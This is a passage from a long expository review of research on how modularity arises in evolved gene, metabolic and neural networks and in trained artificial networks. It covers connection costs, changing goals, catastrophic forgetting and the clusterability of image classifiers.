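This happens because small numbers change slowly under multiplication. If a typical mutation changes a number by a quarter, it moves 0.8 by 0.2 but 0.01 by only 0.0025. A population in the middle of the line therefore drifts quickly, and once it comes near an end it tends to stay there. With some multiplying rules, strengths also shrink more easily than they grow. For example, a factor of 0.5 may be as likely as a factor of 1.5, but undoing a halving takes a factor of 2. The result doesn't require this bias, because Friedlander and colleagues also got it with a rule that made doubling as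 likely as halving.

The penalty on squared connection strengths in Kashtan and colleagues' 2009 model spreads the work over both connections, whereas mutations that multiply strengths concentrate it in one. Whether a pressure for economy produces sparse networks therefore depends on its form.

Friedlander and colleagues then asked when sparse networks are also modular. They simulated a system with two layers of connections, one from signals to regulatory proteins and one from these proteins to genes. Each layer is a matrix, and the product of the two, AB, had to equal a goal matrix G that specifies how strongly each signal should affect each gene.

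Suppose each signal should affect only its own gene, so that G is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any invertible matrix A produces this G when B is its inverse, and almost all such pairs are full of non-zero entries. With a fixed goal and no penalty on connections, evolution found one of these non-modular pairs when mutations were additive. When mutations were multiplicative, A and B both became diagonal, so every signal had its own path to its gene.

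When every signal had to affect every gene, multiplicative mutations still produced as many zeros as the goal allowed, but no modules. In some runs, both matrices became triangular, with only zeros on one side of the diagonal. A triangular matrix is nearly half empty but doesn't divide into separate blocks. In this model, the mutation rule makes the network sparse, and the goal determines whether the sparse network is modular. The test is whether the matrices have the block structure of the goal, so sparsity alone can't produce a positive result, although it can when modularity is measured with Q.

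The model is linear, and its results hold only under certain conditions. If selection is too strict, populations can't move far enough to find the sparse solutions. Additive mutations can also produce sparse networks if connection strengths can't become negative. But most biological networks have negative connections, since genes can repress one another and neurons can inhibit one another.

### Short connections in networks that learn

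Jacobs and Jordan (1992) had earlier tested the idea that limiting wiring leads to modules, using networks that learn during their lifetime. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, they trained networks with a built-in bias toward short connections. The networks tended to divide tasks into subtasks. Their units also came to respond to limited regions of the input and formed map-like arrangements that shared some features with sensory maps in the brain.

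Clune and colleagues report that a later study could not reproduce this result with other learning algorithms and so questioned how general it was. The study they cite, Bullinaria's *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001), mentions Jacobs and Jordan's finding without disputing it, and none of its experiments include a preference for short connections. It questions instead whether modules help a network learn two tasks at once when connections are not penalized.

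Bullinaria's networks received one of nine patterns in one of nine positions on a 25-pixel retina. They had to identify both the pattern ("what") and its position ("where"). Every network learned by gradient descent, while evolution set the learning rates and how many of the 18 hidden units fed the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. A network was fully modular if no hidden unit fed both.

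The result depended on the error measure used in learning. Modular networks evolved with squared error, but with cross-entropy, which is better suited to classification, the networks evolved to share all their hidden units between the tasks. These networks also learned faster than the modular ones. When Bullinaria doubled the number of hidden units, cross-entropy still produced non-modular networks, but under squared error even a different random seed could change the outcome.

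Bullinaria later explained the difference in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*. Let o be a unit's output, between 0 and 1, and t the correct answer. With squared error, the change in a weight is proportional to (t − o)·o(1 − o), and with cross-entropy it is proportional to t − o alone. If the output is 0.01 and should be 1, the extra factor o(1 − o) is about 0.01, so learning from squared error is about 100 times slower at the same learning rate. A shared hidden unit receives conflicting corrections from the two tasks, which can push an output to the wrong extreme. Such mistakes are hard to undo with squared error, and separate modules help avoid them. With cross-entropy, the networks recover easily and can benefit from the extra connections.

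Bullinaria then limited the connections between hidden units and outputs to a fraction f of those possible, and let the error measure evolve too. Evolution met the limit mostly by having fewer hidden units serve both tasks, rather than by thinning out connections at random. The number of shared units fell almost in a straight line as f decreased, reached about zero at f = 0.5, and stayed there as f fell further.

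This is the expected result if evolution removes connections between tasks before any others. Each task has nine outputs, so a shared unit has 18 connections and a unit that serves one task has nine. If all units keep every connection to the tasks they serve, the share of units serving both is 2f − 1, which is one half when f is 0.75 and zero when f is 0.5.

The same pattern held for tasks that required networks to sort new examples into classes. For one pair of tasks, modules evolved even with full connectivity, and for another they appeared only as connections became scarce. When networks had fewer than half of their possible connections, modular networks evolved in every case Bullinaria tried. Real brains have far fewer than half of theirs, so he withdrew his earlier doubts about explaining their modularity in this way. His modules are groups of hidden units that serve different outputs,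 so the result does not depend on Q.

Bullinaria limited the number of connections rather than their length because he thought a limit on length might build modularity into the model. If the outputs for two tasks are far apart, short connections will almost inevitably separate the tasks. In an earlier model in which he and a colleague simulated growing connections, modules appeared only when they limited connection length and placed the two groups of outputs far enough apart. This concern applies less to the retina experiments, where a cost on the number of connections had much the same effect as a cost on their length.

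However, Bullinaria's networks learned faster with more connections, including those that did best with modules when connections were scarce. He expects that evolution would increase connectivity towards the maximum if it were physically possible, although the benefit shrinks as networks grow. Without a limit or cost on connections, whether modules evolved would again depend on the task and how the network learns.

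## Do living organisms fit these explanations?

Changing goals and penalties on connections can produce modules in simulations, but this doesn't establish that either pressure produced the modules in living organisms. Biologists have looked for evidence mainly in bacteria, whose habitats differ in how much they change, and in nervous systems, where long connections take a lot of material and energy.

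### Bacteria in changing habitats

A cell's metabolic network consists of the chemical reactions that turn nutrients into energy and building material. The nodes are chemicals, and a connection means that some reaction turns one into the other. A bacterium has to make the amino acid histidine when its surroundings contain none, but can import it when it is available, so making histidine is a subgoal that comes and goes. If modularly varying goals produce modules in nature, bacteria from changing habitats should have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones.

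In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) tested this on 117 species. They ranked six types of habitat by their own judgment of how variable each was, from life with a host to life in soil, and calculated Qm for each species' network. The correlation between variability and Qm was 0.63. In species from variable habitats, most structural modules also matched a single metabolic function, such as making amino acids, whereas modules in species from constant habitats usually mixed several functions.

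The sample contained 35 species that can't live without a host, 42 free-living species that often associate with one, and 28 that live in several kinds of environment. The other three types of habitat had only 12 species between them, so the correlation mostly reflects a difference between host-dependent bacteria and the rest.

Host-dependent bacteria also tend to have smaller networks. When Parter and colleagues removed the effect of size statistically, the correlation fell to 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so habitat accounted for about 40% of the variation in Qm before the adjustment, but only about 6% of the variation that size left unexplained. When they instead shrank every network to 60 nodes, the correlation was almost unchanged at 0.59. Because the two controls gave such different results, it is hard to say how much of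 the relationship is due to size.

They also compared two closely related bacteria. *E. coli* moves between the guts of mammals and the outside world, while *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. In *E. coli*, the pathways for histidine and for purines (components of DNA) each make a chemical called AICAR, which is useful because the cell often needs only one pathway. *Buchnera* always makes histidine, so its purine pathway can rely on the AICAR from the histidine pathway, and the two have partly merged.

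This resembles the simulated circuits that lost their modules once the goal stopped changing. It also shows that economy doesn't always favour modules. *Buchnera* needs fewer enzymes because some do two jobs. The simulations that penalised connections didn't penalise nodes, and a shortage of nodes can favour less modular networks.

### The same bacteria with better data

Kreimer, Borenstein and colleagues (2008) extended the comparison to more than 300 species in *The evolution of modularity in bacterial metabolic networks*. They identified three main influences on modularity: network size, the bacterium's niche, and horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism acquires genes from another that is not its parent.

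Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, later found that the links with habitat and gene transfer might come from gaps in the data. Takemoto reanalysed 115 of the 117 species with the same ranking of habitats. The rank correlation between habitat variability and Qm was 0.31 with an early version of a database of metabolic reactions, but −0.03 with an updated version. The correlation between gene transfer and Qm fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant.

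The update had added many reactions, giving the median network 48% more chemicals and 62% more connections. In species from variable habitats, the new connections more often joined chemicals that were already in the network. In host-dependent species, they more often came with new chemicals, as parts of pathways missing from the old data. New connections between old chemicals tend to make existing modules less distinct, while a new pathway can form its own module. Takemoto suggests that this is why Qm fell most in the species from variable habitats. Consistent with this, Qm fell more when a larger share of the new connections joined old chemicals (a correlation of −0.56).

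Takemoto's method differed slightly from that of Parter and colleagues. For example, he connected two chemicals only if carbon atoms pass from one to the other. But he used the same method on both versions of the database, so that difference can't explain why the correlation disappeared from one version to the other. A better search for the best division hardly changed Q.

Other comparisons have also found no link between habitat variability and the modularity of metabolic networks. Takemoto and Borjigin found none in archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria (*Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, 2011). Zhou and Nakhleh found none in a much broader sample that included organisms whose cells have nuclei (*Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, 2012).

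Growth conditions may matter more. Among 383 bacterial species, Takemoto found slightly lower modularity in those that need oxygen and in those that live at extremely high temperatures. He considers the role of habitat unresolved because the habitat ranking may not capture how much conditions vary. The original result is therefore unconfirmed, though not refuted, and is no longer good evidence that changing goals made bacterial metabolism modular.

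A variable habitat could also promote modularity without repeated switches between goals. Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, studied networks that had to sustain life in one or more chemical environments. They defined a module as a set of reactions whose rates are tied together, so they did not need Q. Networks that could sustain life in more environments were more modular, and the modularity could be a by-product of this versatility. These networks are more like Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks, which had to meet several demands at once, than like the circuits that had to readapt after every switch.

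### How economical is the wiring of nervous systems?

If a connection cost made nervous systems modular, they should at least show signs of saving wire. In *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006) calculated which positions for 279 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* would minimise the wiring cost, keeping the mapped connections between them fixed. Most neurons were close to their optimal positions, but some were far from them. Chen and colleagues attribute these exceptions partly to the way growing nerve fibres find their targets and to the special role of command neurons.

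Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Their program repeatedly swapped the positions of neurons or brain areas to find arrangements with less wiring. It shortened the total wiring by 48% in the worm and by 32% among 95 areas of the macaque cortex.

The two results are compatible, because a few badly placed neurons with long connections can account for much of the wiring. A real animal also could not achieve some of the possible saving. Gushchin and Tang (2015) point out in *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* that muscles and sense organs influence where motor and sensory neurons sit, so they allowed only the neurons in between to move in their analysis. In the macaque, brain areas differ greatly in size, and swapping a large one with a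 small one would displace their neighbours. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, the saving fell from 32% to 12.5%.

Even so, the layouts are far from random. In a random layout, about half of all possible swaps of two areas would shorten the wiring, compared with only 29% in the macaque and 19% in the worm.

These tests check whether neurons are in the right places for the connections they have. The connection-cost hypothesis is about which connections exist, and another of Kaiser and Hilgetag's tests comes closer to testing that. They left every neuron or area in place and kept the number of connections the same, but preferentially connected close neighbours. This reduced the wiring by up to 90%. In the macaque network, the chance that two areas connected to the same area were also connected to each other rose from 64% to 77%. But signals needed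 more steps to get from one part of the network to another because the shortcuts were gone.

More than 10% of the macaque's connections span over 40 mm, when the greatest possible distance is 69 mm. Kaiser and Hilgetag suggest that the brain keeps such long connections because they reduce the number of processing steps. They found that the number of steps in the real networks was close to the lowest possible. But networks with randomly placed connections were also within about 2% of the minimum, on a scale from the shortest possible paths to the longest, which weakens this evidence. Short paths are easy to obtain if the amount of wiring doesn't matter. Animals' use of so many long connections needs explaining because shorter ones would take much less wiring.

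Later studies found similar compromises. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* reports that neither saving wire nor cell ancestry can by itself explain how the worm's neurons connect. According to *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, brain regions could be rearranged to use less wiring in all 280 people studied. The idea of a compromise goes back to Ramón y Cajal. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* recounts that he thought neurons sometimes use more material to save time.

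This is roughly what the connection-cost hypothesis requires. Wiring cost can influence evolution without being minimised, and in Clune and colleagues' simulations it also mattered less than performance. However, short connections can raise Q on their own, so finding economical wiring and a high Q in a brain doesn't show that the cost of wiring separated its functions.

### Modules without either pressure

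Gene duplication can produce modules without any selection for them. When a cell's DNA acquires a second copy of a gene, the protein made from the copy interacts with the same partners as the original. If a protein has three partners, all in its own module, a duplicate adds three connections inside the module and none outside. Mutations later remove some of these connections, but the rest are still inside the module. In *Spontaneous emergence of modularity in cellular networks* (2008), Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde argued that the modularity of protein networks therefore does not require changing goals. Takemoto later proposed a model in which metabolic networks also become modular through simple growth. If such explanations are right, modules should appear in constant habitats as well as variable ones, and if duplication is the cause, modules should contain many related genes.

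Horizontal gene transfer could favour modules because a transferred gene is often useless without the genes it works with. A group of genes that works on its own can be useful in a new cell straight away. In simulations that Jun Sun and Michael Deem published in 2007, modularity emerged when the environment changed and individuals could exchange genes. If this explanation is right, recently transferred genes should work together more often than expected by chance.

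The evidence for that prediction depends on how researchers identify transferred genes. *Horizontally transferred genes cluster spatially and metabolically* looked for pairs of transferred genes in *E. coli* whose reactions rise and fall together. One method identified 205 transferred genes with 24 such pairs, about five times the 4.7 expected by chance. A second method identified 85 genes and no such pairs, where chance would have produced fewer than one and a fivefold excess about four. Even the positive result shows only that genes that work together tend to be transferred together, and they may have formed a module long before the transfer.

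Modules might also evolve because they make an organism robust, meaning that it keeps working when something breaks. If damage stays within one module, the rest of the cell can carry on. Hintze and Adami (2008), in *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, describe modularity as one of the features that researchers believe contribute most to robustness. They evolved artificial metabolic networks in environments that differed in predictability and compared them with the protein network of yeast. If robustness is the cause, modules should be most pronounced where mutations or other failures do the most harm. Robustness doesn't require modules, though, since a cell with two copies of every gene could survive many mutations without them.

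Another explanation concerns which traits vary together. Suppose longer front legs would help an animal but longer hind legs would harm it. A mutation that lengthens only the front legs is then better than one that lengthens both, so selection may favour genetic changes that make the two pairs of legs vary independently. Günter Wagner, Mihaela Pavlicev and James Cheverud discussed this kind of selection in a 2007 review, *The road to modularity*. If this explanation is right, traits that selection often changes separately should share few genes, and traits that must change together should share many. To test this, researchers have to measure how mutations affect several traits, because they can't infer these effects from the density of connections in a gene network.

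### Why comparing species rarely settles the question

Several of these causes would produce the same pattern. Bacteria in variable habitats also tend to have larger networks and to acquire more genes from other organisms. Takemoto found a correlation of 0.29 between habitat variability and gene transfer. Zhou and Nakhleh add that fluctuating environments have made metabolism more robust in simulations and in living organisms. If researchers did find a solid link between variable habitats and modularity, it could reflect changing goals, gene transfer, robustness or some combination of them.

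The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zhou and Nakhleh point out that species with modular networks may adapt more easily and therefore colonise more habitats, in which case modularity would come before the variable habitat. They also found that networks with similar modularity scores can divide into quite different modules, so two species with the same score may have become modular in different ways.

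Reconstructing early networks could in principle show whether more or less modular ones came first, but the results conflict. Kreimer and colleagues inferred the networks of ancestral bacteria and found that modularity tended to fall from ancestors to descendants. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes a study of the age of enzymes that suggests fairly random early networks became more modular over time. The two studies used different methods and may not cover the same periods, so both trends could be real.

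Experimental evolution could separate the causes better, because the experimenter decides which population gets which environment. Some populations of a bacterium could evolve on a constant mixture of nutrients, others on mixtures that keep recombining the same nutrients, and others on changing mixtures with little in common. These conditions match those in Kashtan and Alon's simulations. All the populations would start from the same ancestor, so neither ancestry nor initial network size could explain different outcomes. Allowing gene transfer in only half of them would show whether it contributes. Few connections might change during such an experiment, so a change in Q could be hard to detect. It would be more informative to test whether new mutations that impair growth on one nutrient increasingly leave growth on the others intact.

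## Does forgetting push a learning system to separate its skills?

A network that learns two tasks in turn often forgets the first while it learns the second. Separate modules could prevent this, because training on the new task would then change only the weights in that task's module. In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's simulations, gene networks became modular when they had to acquire a new pattern and keep an old one. But selection in those simulations rewarded networks for keeping the old pattern, which ordinary training does not do.

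### How new learning erases old

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, in either order, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that add 2. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

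People usually forget more slowly than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task lost its old pairs abruptly.

However, catastrophic interference can also occur in living brains. French's review describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The switch back to 40 was no faster than the switch to 8, as if the rats had retained nothing from the first training. Rats that had learned both intervals in the same period could later switch between them quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning movements also show catastrophic interference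 under some conditions but not others.

### Why shared weights interfere

Let a be the gradient of the loss on task A, which lists how steeply that loss rises with each weight, and let b be the gradient for task B. One step of gradient descent on B changes the weights by −r·b, where r sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by each weight's slope times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights:

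change in loss on A ≈ −r (a · b) = −r Σ aᵢbᵢ

Practising B improves A if the dot product a · b is positive and damages A if it is negative. If the two tasks use disjoint sets of weights, then aᵢ or bᵢ is zero for every weight, so the dot product is zero.

Once the network has learned A perfectly, a is zero and the formula predicts no damage from the next step. But that step can move the weights away from the best point for A. The gradient for A is then no longer zero, and further steps on B increase the loss on A. Disjoint weights prevent this too, because the loss on A doesn't depend on B's weights.

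For example, suppose a single unit has two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires 0 for (1, 0). If training on A has brought both weights to 0.4, the output on A is 0.8 and the loss is 0.02. Each gradient is the error times the input, so a = (−0.2, −0.2) for A and b = (0.4, 0) for B, and their dot product is −0.08. With a learning rate of r = 0.1, a step on B should raise the loss on A by about 0.008. The exact increase is 0.0088.

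If training on B continues, w₁ falls to 0 and w₂ stays at 0.4. The output on A is then 0.4, and the loss on A is 0.18, nine times what it was before. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone can't reach them because it never changes w₂.

Using separate directions for the two tasks can protect an old skill from interference as well as using separate weights can. If A's input were (0, 1), A would depend only on w₂ and B only on w₁. If A instead kept its input (1, 1) and B's input were (1, −1), both tasks would use both weights, but each step on B would raise one weight by exactly as much as it lowered the other. The output on A, which is the sum of the weights, would stay the same.

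French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, made a similar argument about the activity of hidden units. Training barely changes the weights from a unit that is almost inactive, so two patterns interfere mainly through the units active for both. A look-up table has no such overlap and forgets nothing when it gains an entry, but it can't generalise to new inputs.

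French sought a compromise by making hidden activity sparser. At every training step, his method slightly raised the activity of the most active hidden units, lowered that of the others, and adjusted the incoming weights to match. A network with eight hidden units learned 11 associations and then a twelfth. With ordinary training, it then needed 330 cycles on average to relearn one of the first 11. French's method reduced this to 81 cycles when it favoured one hidden unit and 53 when it favoured two, but with four the network needed 326 and the benefit was gone. French expected sparser activity to make the network generalise less well, and his later review cites studies that found this. In his experiment, the separation came from a training rule designed to reduce forgetting, not from forgetting itself.

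### Two tasks at the same time

Two tasks can also interfere when a network learns them together. Each training step follows the sum of their gradients, which partly cancel when they have opposite signs for a shared weight. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, suggested that such interference might explain why the primate brain identifies objects in one pathway and processes their locations in another.

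They trained networks on the task that Bullinaria later used, which was to identify both a pattern on a small retina and its position. In some networks, every hidden unit fed both sets of outputs. In others, some hidden units fed only the "what" outputs and the rest fed only the "where" outputs. The split networks did better only when both groups had enough units, in which case they formed more efficient internal representations. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990) described the condition more simply in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, as splitting the hidden units in the right proportion.

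The experimenters built the split into the networks, so the study is evidence that modules can help, but not that training creates them. Bullinaria notes that standard gradient descent tends to spread processing over all the hidden units. His own simulations also cast doubt on the advantage of modules, which depended on the squared error that Rueckl and colleagues had used and disappeared with cross-entropy.

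Some of his further tests make it less likely that the non-modular result was an accident of one setting. When he let the error measure evolve too, it became almost pure cross-entropy, and the networks remained non-modular. They stayed non-modular with anywhere from 9 hidden units, the fewest that could perform the task, to 1,000. He reports that adding a small constant to the slope of the output units, a standard fix for squared error, was enough to make non-modular networks evolve. Interference between tasks therefore doesn't always make separation worthwhile, at least when connections are plentiful.

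### Remembering food from one season to the next

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) is the most direct test of whether modules reduce forgetting. Its simulated animals had to learn which foods to eat. Summer had four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and winter had four others. Each season lasted five days, and an animal encountered each of that season's foods once a day. Summer and winter alternated for three years. Each food stayed nutritious or poisonous throughout an animal's life, so an animal that remembered what it had learned one summer could eat correctly from the first day of the next. The program chose at random which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous for each lifetime, so animals could not inherit the answers.

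Each animal's brain was a small layered network. Eight inputs indicated the food, two more signalled reward or punishment after eating, and one output decided whether to eat. Some neurons were neuromodulatory, meaning that they controlled learning in other neurons. Whenever the network was active, a weight that could learn changed by

0.04 × m × (activity of the sending neuron) × (activity of the receiving neuron),

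where m, between −1 and 1, was the signal that the receiving neuron got from the neuromodulatory ones. With m at zero, the weight stayed as it was. A network could thus in principle switch learning on for summer's connections and leave winter's alone.

Populations of 400 networks evolved for 20,000 generations. In 100 runs, selection depended on performance and on behaving differently from the rest of the population. In another 100 runs, it also depended on the number of connections in three-quarters of comparisons. A network that ate everything or nothing had a performance score of 0.5, and one that made every eating decision correctly scored 1.

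| Median or share at the end of evolution | No connection cost | Connection cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Reward inputs in a separate module from food inputs | 4% | 31% |
| Performance when forced to forget each season | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Ellefsen and colleagues measured retention in the best networks from the top 50 runs of each treatment. They left out the other runs because many networks evolved without a connection cost never learned the foods of one or both seasons, which left them little or nothing to forget. The chosen networks learned winter foods for 50 days and then summer foods for 20. Those evolved with a connection cost kept more of their winter knowledge and also learned the summer foods better. Over simulated lifetimes, they forgot roughly as many sets of foods as the others, but since they had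 learned more, they forgot a smaller share of what they had learned.

In the forced-forgetting runs, the program reset the learned weights to random values at the end of every season, so no network could carry anything over. The advantage of the connection cost disappeared. Networks that had evolved without the cost did better when forced to forget, scoring 0.91 instead of 0.78. What they had learned in one season seems to have interfered with the next.

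Both treatments had the same seasons and rewarded animals that remembered. The networks without a connection cost still ended up less modular, and most of them remained poor at the task. The threat of forgetting was therefore not enough to create modules, and the difference in modularity came from the connection cost. To find out whether forgetting adds anything, an experimenter would have to vary the threat of forgetting while keeping the cost constant.

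It is also unclear how much of the better memory is due to modularity. The networks with the connection cost had fewer than half as many connections, and sparser networks tend to have a higher Q, so the rise in Q from 0.20 to 0.25 is weak evidence of better organisation. Performance correlated with both sparsity and modularity. Ellefsen and colleagues favour modularity as the explanation, but acknowledge that sparsity might have reduced forgetting. They also suggest that separating the reward signals from the food inputs may have helped the networks learn in general.

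### Did the modules match the skills?

The original idea was that the networks would have separate modules for summer and winter. Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, point out that Ellefsen and colleagues' networks had no such modules, which left the central claim untested.

Velez and Clune therefore made learning local. They gave every neuron a position in a plane and added two sources of a simulated chemical, one on the left that was active only in summer and one on the right that was active only in winter. Each source affected learning only in nearby neurons. The foods differed from those in the earlier study. Each was a list of three binary features, one of which determined whether it was safe in a given season, and both seasons used the same three inputs.

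From one season to the next, networks with the local signals retained a median of 91.8% of the sets of foods they knew, compared with 29.6% for networks with ordinary neuromodulation. The researchers then switched learning off and tested the networks on both seasons. The median network with local signals scored a perfect 1, and the median network without them scored 0.75, the score for knowing one season and guessing the other.

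Velez and Clune identified functional modules by looking for the smallest part of each network that still performed as well as the whole. In the best networks, this part usually consisted of two separate paths, one for summer and one for winter. A few networks without local signals also had well-separated paths, and these forgot little. This supports the claim that separate modules protect skills, but it is a correlation across networks that also differed in other ways.

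The study gives less support to the idea that forgetting creates the modules. Networks with ordinary neuromodulation evolved under the same alternating seasons for as many generations, and in most of them each season's learning kept changing weights that the other season needed. A connection cost made no difference to performance here, which Velez and Clune attribute to the easier task. The separation depended on two sources they had placed by hand and tied to the seasons. In preliminary experiments, it was difficult to evolve the placement of such sources.

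### When does training reward retention?

Gradient descent on task B takes the step −r·b, which doesn't depend on the loss on A. If two changes to the weights improve B equally, training doesn't favour the one that does less damage to A, even if someone who wants both skills would find that damage catastrophic. Sequential training can still leave some skills separate by chance, or because the tasks have little in common. Forgetting can favour separation systematically only if some other process rewards keeping old skills.

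Evolution can supply the reward if animals need old skills again within a lifetime, as in the food experiments. Meta-learning can do so too. It is training in two loops, where the inner loop learns a task and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights, or the learning rule, so that the inner loop works better. Suppose the outer loop tries to make the loss on A low after one inner step on B. To first order, that loss is

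(loss on A before the step) − r (a · b).

The outer loop can reduce forgetting by raising the dot product a · b. If the dot product is negative, separating the tasks raises it to zero, so practising B no longer harms A. A positive dot product is better still, because practising B then improves A, so this kind of meta-learning favours helpful sharing over separation.

Replay mixes examples of the old task into training on the new one. If old and new examples count equally, the step becomes −r(a + b), and the loss on A changes by about −r(a · a + a · b). A therefore improves unless its conflict with B is strong enough to make a · b less than −a · a. In the two-weight example, replay leads to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. B uses only w₁, and A's answer comes entirely from w₂. If the desired output for B were 1 instead of 0, replay would lead to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and both answers would come from w₁. Replay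 preserves both skills in either case, but whether they end up separate depends on the tasks.

An explicit penalty on changing the weights that A needs pushes more directly toward separation, because new learning has to rely more on changing the other weights. Velez and Clune mention methods that decide which weights to freeze for old tasks and which to leave free for new ones. But the new task may still use the frozen weights without changing them. The old skill is then preserved, but the two skills may not be independent, since damage to the frozen weights could disrupt both.

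Rewarding retention is also not always enough to produce modules. Ellefsen and colleagues' networks were selected for retention, but without a connection cost they did not evolve separate modules for the two seasons. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks did become modular under a similar demand, without a connection cost. Those networks started out sparse and did not learn during their lifetimes, so evolution only had to find a suitable set of connections. In the food experiments, it had to find a way to direct learning to the right connections at the right time, which takes several coordinated mutations.

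### Separate neurons or separate directions?

Even where retention favours separation, the derivation requires only that the changes from learning one task have no effect on the other. Orthogonal directions in shared neurons can achieve this, so the derivation doesn't predict that each skill will get its own neurons.

Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, studied both possibilities in artificial networks. They found that specialised groups of neurons emerged to support complex behaviour, such as responses that depend on context, only when the network's input was low-dimensional, varying along few independent directions. They also identified conditions under which modules appear as orthogonal subspaces of the whole population's activity. Modules emerged without any restriction on the wiring. They attribute separate groups of neurons to the form of the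 input together with the demands of the task, so modules in a network that learned several tasks do not by themselves show that it had to avoid forgetting.

Johnston and Fusi also found that modular representations allowed faster learning of related tasks, while non-modular ones made it easier to learn unrelated tasks. A system that often has to learn unrelated tasks may therefore do better with less separation between its skills, if it has another way to keep the old ones.

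### Learning after broad training

Forgetting also depends on what a network learned beforehand. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes Phil Hetherington's technique of first training a network on many items similar to those it will meet later. According to French's review, Hetherington and Ken McRae found that this eliminated catastrophic interference in domains with a lot of internal structure. The early training captures the domain's regularities, so a new item resembles what the network has already learned and requires little change. Other researchers reached a similar conclusion about domains such as language, where new items combine familiar parts.

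Developers similarly train language models on a very large sample of text, then fine-tune them by training them further on narrower data. If the early results carry over, broad training should make these models less prone to forgetting than McCloskey and Cohen's network, at least when the new data resemble the old. The networks in those studies were tiny, so we can't use them to estimate how much a large model forgets.

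Less forgetting would also leave less for modules to prevent. When fine-tuning does damage an old skill, the derivation still applies. The damage pushes the model towards separate modules only if training rewards retention in some way, such as by including old examples or penalising change.

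## Do ordinary trained networks divide labour on their own?

Changing goals, connection costs and rewards for remembering all add pressures beyond the need for correct answers. Ordinary training involves little or no such added pressure. A developer mixes examples of all the network's tasks and uses gradient descent to reduce the average loss. If modules still appear, those added pressures are not necessary for modules to form.

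### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for structural modules in image classifiers. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection. They then used a program to divide the network into 12 groups, with the aim of keeping strong connections within groups. For each group, they calculated the share of its neurons' total connection weight that led out of the group. A lower share meant a more modular network.

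Uneven weights can lower the share by themselves, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. They pruned some networks, deleting 90% of the weights in the last phase of training. They trained others with dropout, which silences random neurons, or with an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The table gives some of the results, with the shares averaged over the 12 groups.

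| Network and training | Share leaving the group | Same share in shuffled copies | Networks more modular than all their shuffled copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| The same, dropout and pruned | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| The same, L1 penalty, not pruned | 76% | 54% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 89% | 89% | 0 of 5 |
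| Larger convolutional, small photographs | 68% | 32% | 0 of 5 |
| The same, dropout and pruned | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

Plain training made the fully connected networks slightly but consistently more modular than their shuffled copies. It did not do this for the convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Six large networks trained by other researchers on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, were each more modular than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, though often by tiny margins. In one network, 34.4% of the weight left the average group, compared with 34.9% after shuffling.

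Most of these networks are far from modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports similar experiments and calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Of ten networks trained on small photographs, one was more modular than all its shuffled copies and five were less modular than all of theirs.

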